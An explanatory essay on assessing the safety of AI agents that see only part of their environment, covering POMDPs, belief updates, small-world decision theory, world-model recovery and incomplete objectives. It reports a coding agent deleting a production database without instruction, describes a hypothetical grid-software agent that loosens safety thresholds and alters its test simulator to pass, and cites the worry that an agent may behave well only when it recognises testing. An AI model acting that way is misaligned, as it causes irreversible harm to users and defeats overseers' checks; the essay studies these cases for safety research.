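# Judging the safety of AI agents when the full state of the world cannot be observed

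## What does it mean for an agent to see only part of its world?

An AI agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives information back, and uses it to choose its next action. Many current agents consist of a large language model (LLM) connected to tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output goes back into the model's text input. That output nearly always describes only a small part of the environment. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026), a mathematical study of tool-using agents, lists the information available to such an agent, which includes the prompt, the results of its tool calls, and retrieved snippets of text. This information leaves out files the agent has not opened and other programs that depend on those files.

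Researchers call an agent's situation partial observability when its observations are not enough to determine what state the environment is in. This matters for safety because the harm an action does usually depends on the state of the environment when the agent acts. For example, deleting a file is routine cleanup when it is a leftover copy but causes serious loss when no other copy exists.

Suppose a software company tells an agent to delete a storage volume, which is a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider. The volume is named "staging", the programmers' word for a rehearsal copy of a system, as opposed to "production", the live copy that customers use. The agent cannot see whether production also uses this volume. An engineer may have attached it to production in a hurry and never renamed it. Deleting the volume frees some disk space if it is isolated, but destroys customer data if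 production shares it.

### States, policies and the standard model

The state is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what can happen next. An observation is the information about the state that the agent or its monitor receives. In the example, whether production shares the volume is part of the state, and the name "staging" is an observation.

A complete state description has the Markov property, which means that once the present state and the action are known, earlier history doesn't improve a prediction of what follows. If the state includes that production shares the volume, it doesn't matter who attached it or when. Observations generally lack this property. The same command can have opposite results on two volumes called "staging", and an old log entry may be the only clue that distinguishes them.

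This situation, in which two different states produce the same observations, is called aliasing. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent leaving an office may arrive in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves to reach the printer. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, is not guaranteed to settle on an answer if it treats "hall" as the state. *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) traces partial observability to two causes. Sensors reach only part of the environment, so several states give the same reading, and sensors are noisy, so one state gives several readings. The storage example is mostly due to limited reach, so reading the name more accurately would not help.

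A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can map each state directly to an action when the agent sees the full state of the world. An agent that sees only part of the state needs memory, because otherwise it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Its policy therefore maps the whole history of observations and actions to the next action.

The standard model of an agent that sees only part of its world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the underlying control problem in 1965. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected the later work in operations research to AI. Its version of the model has six parts.

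| Part | In words | In the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | Every condition the environment can be in | Isolated or shared, and what is left after a deletion |
| Actions, A | Everything the agent can do | Delete, inspect, ask the owner |
| Transition function, T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ | Deleting a shared volume leads to lost production data |
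| Reward function, R(s, a) | A number for how good or bad the immediate result is | A small gain if isolated, a large loss if shared |
| Observations, Ω | Everything the agent could receive as information | Names, tool outputs, replies |
| Observation function, O(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′ | How often the name "staging" occurs on volumes of each kind |

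The first four parts alone make up a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the state. Work on LLM agents uses the larger model. In *PABU* (2026), the actions are tool or API requests, the observations are text, and the agent cannot access the state or the reward while it runs. *Represented but Not Used* (November 2026) uses the same model for agents that navigate information on the web and in simple simulated spaces.

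### How evidence changes a belief

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Suppose that production shares 5% of the company's volumes, and that 99% of isolated volumes and 60% of shared ones are named "staging". Among 10,000 volumes, 500 are shared, and 300 of those have the name. Of the 9,500 isolated volumes, 9,405 have it. So 300 of the 9,705 volumes named "staging" are shared, or about 3.1%.

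The name looked like strong evidence, but it lowered the probability that the volume was shared only from 5% to 3.1%, because the name is common on both shared and unshared volumes. Evidence helps distinguish two states only to the extent that its probability differs between them.

Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. The agent first predicts where its action has probably taken the environment, then corrects the prediction in the light of what it observes. In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, the new belief in state s′ after action a and observation o is

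b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all earlier states s, and the divisor is the overall probability of the observation, which makes the new beliefs add up to one. Reading a volume's name changes nothing in the environment, so in the storage example the prediction step leaves the 5% as it was.

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. A robot stands in a row of four squares running west to east. The third is its goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts out considering those three equally likely. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, but it stays put if a wall blocks it. After one attempt to move east without seeing the goal, it assigns probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45% to squares one, two and four. After a second, the probabilities are 10%, 16.4% and 73.6%. The robot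 has observed the same thing each time, but it now favours the fourth square because its model of movement makes it unlikely that a robot starting further west would have missed the goal twice.

Belief updates are easy to get wrong in practice. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm omitted the prediction step, which gives a wrong belief whenever actions change the state. Counting the same piece of evidence several times is also an error. An agent that read the name "staging" ten times and treated the readings as independent observations would arrive at a belief in "shared" of about 0.035%, though it had learned nothing after the first reading.

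Whether 3.1% is low enough depends on the stakes. In a POMDP, the agent compares actions by their expected reward, which is the average of R(s, a) over the belief. By this measure, the deletion is worthwhile only if losing production data is less than about 31 times as bad as freeing the disk space is good, and for most companies the loss would be far worse than that.

A risk that a reviewer might accept once becomes close to a certainty when the agent takes it routinely. If the agent carries out 100 independent deletions of this kind, the chance that all of them go well is 0.969 to the power of 100, or about 4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 96%. This calculation assumes that the deletions are independent. If the same careless engineer had attached all the shared volumes to production, the disasters would cluster, and the chance of at least one would be lower.

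The agent could inspect a volume before deleting it. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of both. Suppose an inspection command lists the services attached to a volume. It reports no production service for 98% of isolated volumes and, because it misses some old connections, for 10% of shared ones. A clean report then lowers the agent's belief that the volume is shared from 3.1% to about 0.3%. If the agent deletes only after a clean report, the chance of a disaster over 100 deletions falls to about 28%, which is a large improvement but still far from safe.

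The belief support is a cruder summary that keeps only the set of states with nonzero probability under the belief, without the probabilities themselves. In the update rule given by *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), the new support contains every state that the action could have reached from the old support and in which the observation could have occurred. Applying this rule requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their exact probabilities. The support is the basis for shields, which are filters that block every action that could lead to a listed unsafe state. Ignoring the probabilities makes decisions more cautious. For example, a shared volume could still have the name and the clean inspection report, so "shared" stays in the support, and a rule that required certainty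 would forbid the deletion.

LLM agents do not normally carry out any of these calculations. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that, as commonly deployed, they act on a growing text log and hold no explicit belief over hidden states. Two logs that justify the same belief can therefore lead to different actions because their wording or order differs. The POMDP describes the problem such an agent faces but is a poor description of how the agent solves it.

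### The agent, the monitor and the human judge

Safety decisions involve at least three observers with different information. The agent has the instruction, the volume's name and whatever its tools return. An automatic monitor, a program that issues warnings or blocks commands, may have access only to the command and the credential that came with it. A human judge, who approves actions in advance or rates the work afterwards, often reads only a summary, but may know things that nobody wrote down, such as that production moved to a different disk last spring. Each observer can have a different belief about the same state, and a deletion that is reasonable given one belief may be reckless given another.

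A real incident in April 2026 shows how far apart the views can be. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Unlike the agent in the invented example, this one had not been told to delete anything; it was trying to fix a credential mismatch. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the explanation the agent gave when asked afterwards. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the agent admitted it had guessed that deleting a "staging" volume would affect only staging. An explanation written after the event is weak evidence of what led the model to act, but the mistake it describes is a case of aliasing.

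The hosting company, Railway, saw the same event as a request to its programming interface with a valid token. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's own blog, that the interface ran the request just as it would have run one from a deployment script. Abdelwahab adds that a human knows that "production" and "staging" mean different things even where the interface treats them alike. The people who knew this were not asked to confirm the deletion. Together, the observers had enough information to stop it, but nobody combined that information in time.

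### Safety properties, open-ended environments and catastrophe

To call an agent safe, one has to say what must not happen. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally defines a safety property as one which stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. For example, "the agent never deletes a volume that production uses" is a safety property. "The agent eventually deletes the old volume" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. An agent that never acts satisfies the first property but not the second.

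*RECREG* (2026) applies the formal definition of a safety property to agents that learn by trial and error. Under this definition, every run that violates the property has a bad prefix, which is a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For many such properties, a simple automaton can read a run step by step and recognise a bad prefix as soon as it is complete. But the automaton in *RECREG* reads labels attached to the states of an MDP, where the state is known. A monitor that has only observations must guess the labels. In the storage example, the bad prefix ends when the agent deletes a shared volume, but the command looks exactly the same as one that deletes an isolated volume.

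The discussion so far has assumed that someone has listed the possible states. Kaelbling and colleagues start from a complete and correct model of how the world works, and they name the need to enumerate its states as a weakness of their methods. This is possible for an office corridor but not for an open-ended environment, because nobody can list all its relevant objects, events and hazards in advance. The storage model has only the states "isolated" and "shared". It has no state in which a court has ordered the company to preserve the volume, or in which a billing job reads from it every December. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the listed states, so no observation can raise the belief in a state that the modeller left out.

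People usually discover such omissions when they cause problems. After the PocketOS incident, Railway recovered the lost data and changed its interface so that deletions wait 48 hours and customers can undo them. The accident did damage, but the people involved could learn from it. A catastrophic outcome is harm so large or irreversible that people cannot let it happen in order to learn from it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, focuses on the extreme cases, human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. He points out that testing an agent for such risks in the real world could itself cause the harm. Tests in an artificial environment are also unreliable, because an advanced agent might recognise the test and behave harmlessly until its release. He adds that there is often time to correct human mistakes because people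 act slowly and on a limited scale, and that fast agents working at large scale would remove this advantage.

Osogami, who proposes judging sequences of actions instead of states, argues that nobody knows precisely what would trigger a global catastrophe, so nobody can say which measurable features of the world a monitor should watch for warning signs. Observing the whole state would avoid that choice, but it is equally infeasible.

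## Why can the full state of the world not be observed or modelled?

An agent cannot observe or model the full state of its world for four reasons. Its sensors do not reach most of the world, and no sensor can detect some facts, such as what another person intends. The agent is also smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot store an exact model of that world. Finally, a complete model would have to include the agent itself. More sensors would let the agent observe more distant facts, but they would not solve the last two problems. How much these four problems matter for safety depends on what a full description has to contain.

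### Small worlds and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard definition of a state in decision theory in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. The revised edition (Savage, 1972) defines the world as the object that concerns a person, and a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The world can be as small as one egg, which has two states, good and rotten. A dozen eggs have 2¹², or 4,096, states. Savage's largest example is the entire past, present and future of the universe.

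Savage writes that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. His main objection to always using the whole universe is that this world is vague, and he doubts that anyone could make it precise without losing its universality. For practical decisions he uses small worlds, which leave out distinctions between states of the grand world. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state in the world of the brown egg, but it covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen. In the storage example, the state "isolated" covers both volumes that nobody needs and volumes that a court has ordered the company to preserve.

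Under Savage's theory, a person chooses one plan that covers every contingency, which he sums up in the proverb "Look before you leap". He calls planning a whole life this way "utterly ridiculous" and adds that people cannot do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. They have to confine their attention to a small world in which they can look ahead. Savage could not formulate criteria for choosing that small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. *Making decisions in large worlds* accepts the restriction to small worlds and argues that deciding under uncertainty in general needs something beyond Bayesian decision theory.

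The outcomes in a small world also leave out distinctions. Savage's character Jones compares a sedan with a convertible as if he knew how much he would enjoy each, although the convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. The outcome "volume deleted" is likewise a gamble, because its value depends on what the deletion leads to.

This can distort probabilities. Suppose that a volume will fail on one day of a 30-day month, with each day equally likely, and that a failure on the last day costs 30 times as much because a billing job runs then. If the company can protect the volume either on the last day or on all 29 other days, it should choose the last day. An observer whose model has only the outcomes "kept" and "lost" would misread such choices. In Savage's formula, the probability that the observer infers for an event B is

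Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) ÷ E(h − g)

where P(B) is the true probability and h − g is the difference in value between the two outcomes. The last day gets a probability of 30/59, or 51%, when the true figure is 3.3%. A monitor that learned its risk estimates from people's approvals could mix up odds and stakes in the same way. Savage thought such a small world unlikely to fool anyone, but he found no practical test for the fault and considered that a reason for caution.

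### Facts that no sensor reports

The further ahead an agent predicts, the more of the world it has to observe. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour one step ahead therefore requires observing 9 cells, and predicting it two steps ahead requires 25. Predicting k steps ahead requires (2k + 1)² cells, or 40,401 for 100 steps. The rule is simple and involves no chance, so an observer lacks only the colours of distant cells.

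Similarly, a list of attached services may be enough for the storage agent to predict what a deletion will do in the next second. But the deletion's effects by the end of the year also depend on jobs that have not started and on whether somebody removes the backups.

An engineer may intend to attach the volume to production tomorrow, but no log records that until she acts. The agent can try to infer her intention from her behaviour, for example by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that this method can fully determine a goal only from optimal behaviour across several environments. Watching the engineer detach a volume in one environment doesn't reveal whether she means to discard it or move it to another server. Asking her would help if she has made up her mind and answers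 truthfully.

A prediction can also fail because people react to it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes someone mapping the final route of a road under construction, when the builders will see the map and choose a different route to prove it wrong. No map can then be accurate, however good the surveying. The same problem arises if an attacker can read a monitor's forecast before acting.

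### A model that has to fit inside the agent

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside, and his mind can hold the whole game and every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, resembles Alexei. It weighs every environment that a computer program could generate, and no computer can run it.

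Counting states shows why Emmy cannot do the same. Suppose her memory holds n bits and everything outside it takes m bits to describe. Her memory can be in 2ⁿ states, but the whole world can be in 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Even if only one bit lies outside her memory, she can tell apart at most half of the world's states.

A world with regularities may have a much shorter description. Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might hold the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, but it could work out the consequences only very approximately. They call uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs logical uncertainty, and standard Bayesian theory does not account for it. Tracking an exact belief takes a lot of computation even with a complete list of the states.

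Leaving the true world out of the model also weakens the guarantees of Bayesian learning. Many of them assume realizability, which means that the learner gives the true environment some probability from the start. Without realizability, one guarantee about prediction still holds. If the learner initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000, the learner's total log loss (using natural logarithms) exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 6.9, however long it runs. This guarantee covers only predictions of what the learner observes. The learner's estimates of hidden variables may still be bad, and its beliefs may oscillate forever. An agent could therefore predict its tool outputs nearly as well as its best hypothesis does and still be wrong about whether production shares the volume.

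A complete model would also have to describe the agent itself in full detail. That description would fill the agent's memory and leave no room for the rest of the world. The model's forecast of the agent's next choice could also influence that choice, which recreates the problem of the road map. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle avoids such paradoxes by giving random answers where a definite one would contradict itself, but agents based on it need unlimited processing power.

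An agent's rough description of itself, such as "this program will send one delete command", is often enough in practice. It is not enough when the danger comes from how the agent itself works, for example when a second copy of the agent is working on the same volume.

### Would a larger agent escape the problem?

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is bigger than any agent in it. An agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn a fixed optimal solution, and should keep adjusting an approximate one. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) places this hypothesis at the opposite end of a scale from the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), who expect deep networks to keep converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

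For safety, the two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to. A perfect statistical model would give the share of volumes named "staging" that production uses, but it would not show whether production uses a particular one.

Whether more memory helps a learner depends on how fast the number of states in the world grows with it. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, calls a world small if it has far fewer states than the learner's memory, and big otherwise. The best way to learn is almost Bayesian in a small world but can be very different in a big one. Ignoring correlations between pieces of evidence is never optimal in a small world, but it may be in a big one.

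Leung then lets memory and complexity grow together. If memory grows faster than complexity, the loss of the best possible learner falls to zero. Otherwise, some loss remains, and under a further assumption performance eventually gets worse. This is relevant to AI agents because companies tend to give more capable agents access to more systems, which makes the agents' worlds larger.

Lewandowski and colleagues formalize the big world hypothesis. They define a universal-local environment as a process that can carry out any computation and in which every part follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite patch of this environment, with cells for input, output and memory. If outside influences reach the memory only through the input cells, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. Whatever the agent's size, its memory is finite, so there are input-output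 patterns it cannot produce. The environment is deterministic, so the agent's uncertainty comes entirely from its size and position.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but the proof covers only an objective they call interactivity, which rewards future behaviour that is complex yet predictable from past behaviour. They describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative. Their proofs show that every agent misses something, but not whether what it misses matters for safety.

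### Keeping only the distinctions that matter

The best reply to all four obstacles is that nobody needs the full state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Savage's definition of a state already contains the word "relevant". A safety monitor could ignore almost everything about the universe if it tracked the few distinctions that harm depends on.

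This reply is correct when the distinctions the model drops make no difference. Treating two states as one is safe if every action is equally likely to cause harm in both, and if the same holds for the states that follow. A lift controller can ignore its passengers' names because its engineers know what makes a lift dangerous. In an open-ended environment, the designer has to decide that a distinction is irrelevant without knowing everything it might affect.

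An agent can partly make up for what it cannot observe by using a long history of observations. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses world models that predict the next observation and reward from the whole history of interaction, without assuming a finite set of states. Two moments that look the same then count as different situations if their pasts differ. But a complete history never occurs twice, so the agent has to treat some pasts as alike to learn anything, which again means choosing a small world.

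A record of past observations works well when later observations supply what earlier ones missed. Jeen studied simulated walking robots whose observations were noisy or sometimes missing. Methods designed for full observation could misidentify the state, the task or both, so Jeen added a memory that compresses past observations and actions. The highest dropout rate in one set of tests was 20%. At that rate, the chance of missing five observations in a row is only 0.03% if the gaps are independent.

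Inspecting the storage volume a second time may be no more informative than rereading its name. If the inspection command misses connections at random each time, a second clean report lowers the probability that production shares the volume from 0.3% to about 0.03%. But if the command cannot detect certain old connections, and so always gives the same report for a given volume, the probability stays at 0.3% even after a thousand clean reports.

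A history of actions and observations cannot distinguish two states if every possible sequence of actions produces the same observations, with the same probabilities, from both. Aliasing can also be a problem when the observations eventually differ, because the difference may appear too late. An undetected connection may become visible only when deleting the volume takes the live system down. Detaching the volume for an hour first might reveal the connection with much less disruption, but such a check is possible only if a harmless test exists and somebody thinks of it.

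Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small example of how memory can help an agent. Two states look identical, and the agent must take a different action in each to reach a third state. A policy that always takes the same action in response to the same observation never reaches the third state. A policy that chooses at random eventually does, and so does one that remembers its last action and alternates. Random movement is harmless in this example, but it would be a poor way to explore a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

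### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

Another argument for optimism is that capable agents must already have learned how their world works. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals contains a world model, meaning an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. They also show how to recover this model from the agent's choices, and suggest using it to check whether plans are safe.

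In their setting, a goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. To find the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, a questioner offers the agent two ways to succeed. One requires the transition to happen at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other requires it to happen more often than that. The agent's first action shows which option it has chosen. As k rises, a capable agent switches from one option to the other, and the switching point gives an estimate of P. The error of the recovered estimate is at most

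√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 101, the error bound is about 0.075 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times P, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible. Reducing the bound to P would take goals of depth 2,221. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent need not learn rare transitions, and a disaster may well be one of them.

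The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that fully observes a finite environment, in which transition probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. This excludes environments where irreversible harm such as extinction or permanent data loss can happen, because the states before the harm could not be reached again. The theorem also does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of that kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

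The method tolerated some departures from the theory. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

In February 2026, Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state produces the same observation, because the test goals do not require the agent to know where it is. The agent only has to work out which of the two options is more likely to succeed. After its first action, it can wander at random, since in a finite world where every state is reachable it will eventually make all the required attempts. It can therefore achieve a goal without ever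 finding out that it has done so. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

The extension also depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. Cifuentes considers goals that refer to observations instead. If all states then produce the same observation, the best policies do not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the agent's behaviour. It is an open question which transitions can still be recovered in less extreme cases.

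This limits the theorem's use for the storage agent. If its developers reward it for clean inspection reports, it need not learn what happens to volumes whose connections the reports always miss. To reward it for leaving production intact, they need another way to check whether it did. Even a perfect record on that goal would show only that the agent had learned how deletions affect shared and isolated volumes. It could still be unable to tell which kind it was about to delete. The recovery procedure also depends on someone naming the states in its questions, so it cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has thought to describe.

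## Why is a fixed list of warning signs not enough?

A monitor that cannot observe the whole state can watch a few chosen features and raise an alarm when one looks dangerous. For the storage agent, the list might contain the volume's name, the services attached to it and the date of its last backup. But Osogami argues that nobody could write such a list for global catastrophes.

A list can fail because it omits the feature that matters. For example, all three items on the storage list may look normal even though a court has ordered the company to preserve the volume. A list can also fail because the agent is trying to score well on it. If the company rewards the agent for cutting the storage bill and keeping the website online, the agent can raise its reward by deleting old backups, which cost money and do nothing for the website.

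### A pedestrian who fitted no category

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software misinterpreted the sensor data.

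The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent movement and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still predict that a person would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their speed.

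In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded the record of where she had been.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
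|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

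The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had built in because the company worried about false alarms. By then, the braking the software was permitted to use could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

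Her successive positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane, but the software had discarded them. The catch-all class "other" did not make up for the incomplete list, because Uber had paired it with the optimistic assumption that an unknown object stays where it is. Slowing down for every unidentified object near the road would have been safer, but it would have caused many needless stops.

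The categories were only one of several causes. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risks.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

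### What optimisation does to unmentioned attributes

The woman in Tempe was not trying to get past the software's categories. An agent that pursues an incomplete objective may cause harm more systematically, as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows with a mathematical model.

In the model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The human's utility, a number measuring how good a state is, rises when any attribute rises. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising at once, and each has a lowest possible value. The robot changes the world gradually until its objective is as high as it can go.

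By Theorem 1, if this process settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose that one of them ended above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective does mention. This would increase the objective, so the state was not final. This can happen without any hostile intention, because using up an unmentioned attribute does not lower the robot's objective.

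Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

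| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| After full optimisation | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

If the system trades the last two attributes evenly for the first two, utility climbs from 16 to 20 and then declines. The objective, which is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the objective would miss the decline. Utility drops below its starting value only when revenue and engagement quality both pass 7. By then the objective has risen from 2 to 14, and its maximum is 14.14. The final 1% of its increase takes utility from 16 down to 14.1.

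Theorem 1 does not prove that the final state is worse than the first. If all four attributes had started at 1, utility would have risen from 4 to 14.1. The damage is also limited here because no attribute can fall below zero.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which every incomplete objective eventually does serious harm:

- For any level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is compact, which means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
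- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

If the first condition holds, full optimisation will bring utility down to any chosen level or lower, provided that an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough. If the first condition fails, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete objective while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute adds less utility than the last, or requires giving up more of the other attributes.

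How much harm an incomplete objective can do therefore depends on how bad the things it leaves out can get. For the storage agent, the worst case may be losing all the company's data, which is severe but limited. The model also rests on the assumptions that the robot optimises completely and that all the attributes compete for the same resources. An agent that stops early may do more good than harm, as the recommender does for most of its path.

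### Changing the list while the agent works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the human revise the objective at regular intervals, each time selecting the attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. At the start of the recommender example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer was right to begin with the first two. When every attribute has reached 5, all four sensitivities equal 0.1, and the designer should stop the system.

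Theorem 3 guarantees that small steps chosen in this way raise utility if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to benefit a mentioned one. Without this assumption, the robot might ruin an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world only slightly between reviews, and it must not prevent the human from changing its objective.

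The proposal has a more serious limitation when the state is partly hidden. In the model, the human sees the complete state at every review and knows the sensitivity of every attribute. But if nobody can measure community well-being, for example, nobody will notice when it needs to go on the list. Regular updates can fix a list that is short because attributes take a lot of work to write down and measure, but they cannot add an attribute that nobody observes or has thought of.

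Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that holds all unmentioned attributes constant, which is the idea behind impact measures. They expect this to be hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers could also write a much longer list from the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate at least how much information such a list would need. Their results apply to objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. They don't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating a human.

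Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of power outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

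Their theorem concerns the number of bits of information that an objective contains about what the designer really wants. If a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold for catastrophe, then

bits ≥ (1 ÷ α) × D

D = V log₂(V ÷ q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) ÷ (1 − q))

V is the safety threshold, the average true reward below which performance counts as catastrophic. The baseline q is roughly the average true reward the agent would get by pursuing an arbitrary objective unrelated to what the designer wants. D measures the gap between V and q. When q is very small, D grows roughly in line with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

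The attainability α is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses α for the most attainable outcome. Picking out a single safe outcome is of little use if the agent probably can't reach it, so the objective has to cover alternatives. The factor 1 ÷ α is roughly the number of safe outcomes it has to cover.

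With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, D is about 2.33 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. If the designer conveys the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice carries at most one bit. The designer would then need to make at least 2.3 million choices, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

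Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for a coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. The contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, and therefore millions or billions of terabytes.

Both figures assume an attainability of one in a million, so the difference between them comes entirely from D. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 bits to 9 bits. For D to reach one terabyte, the baseline would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

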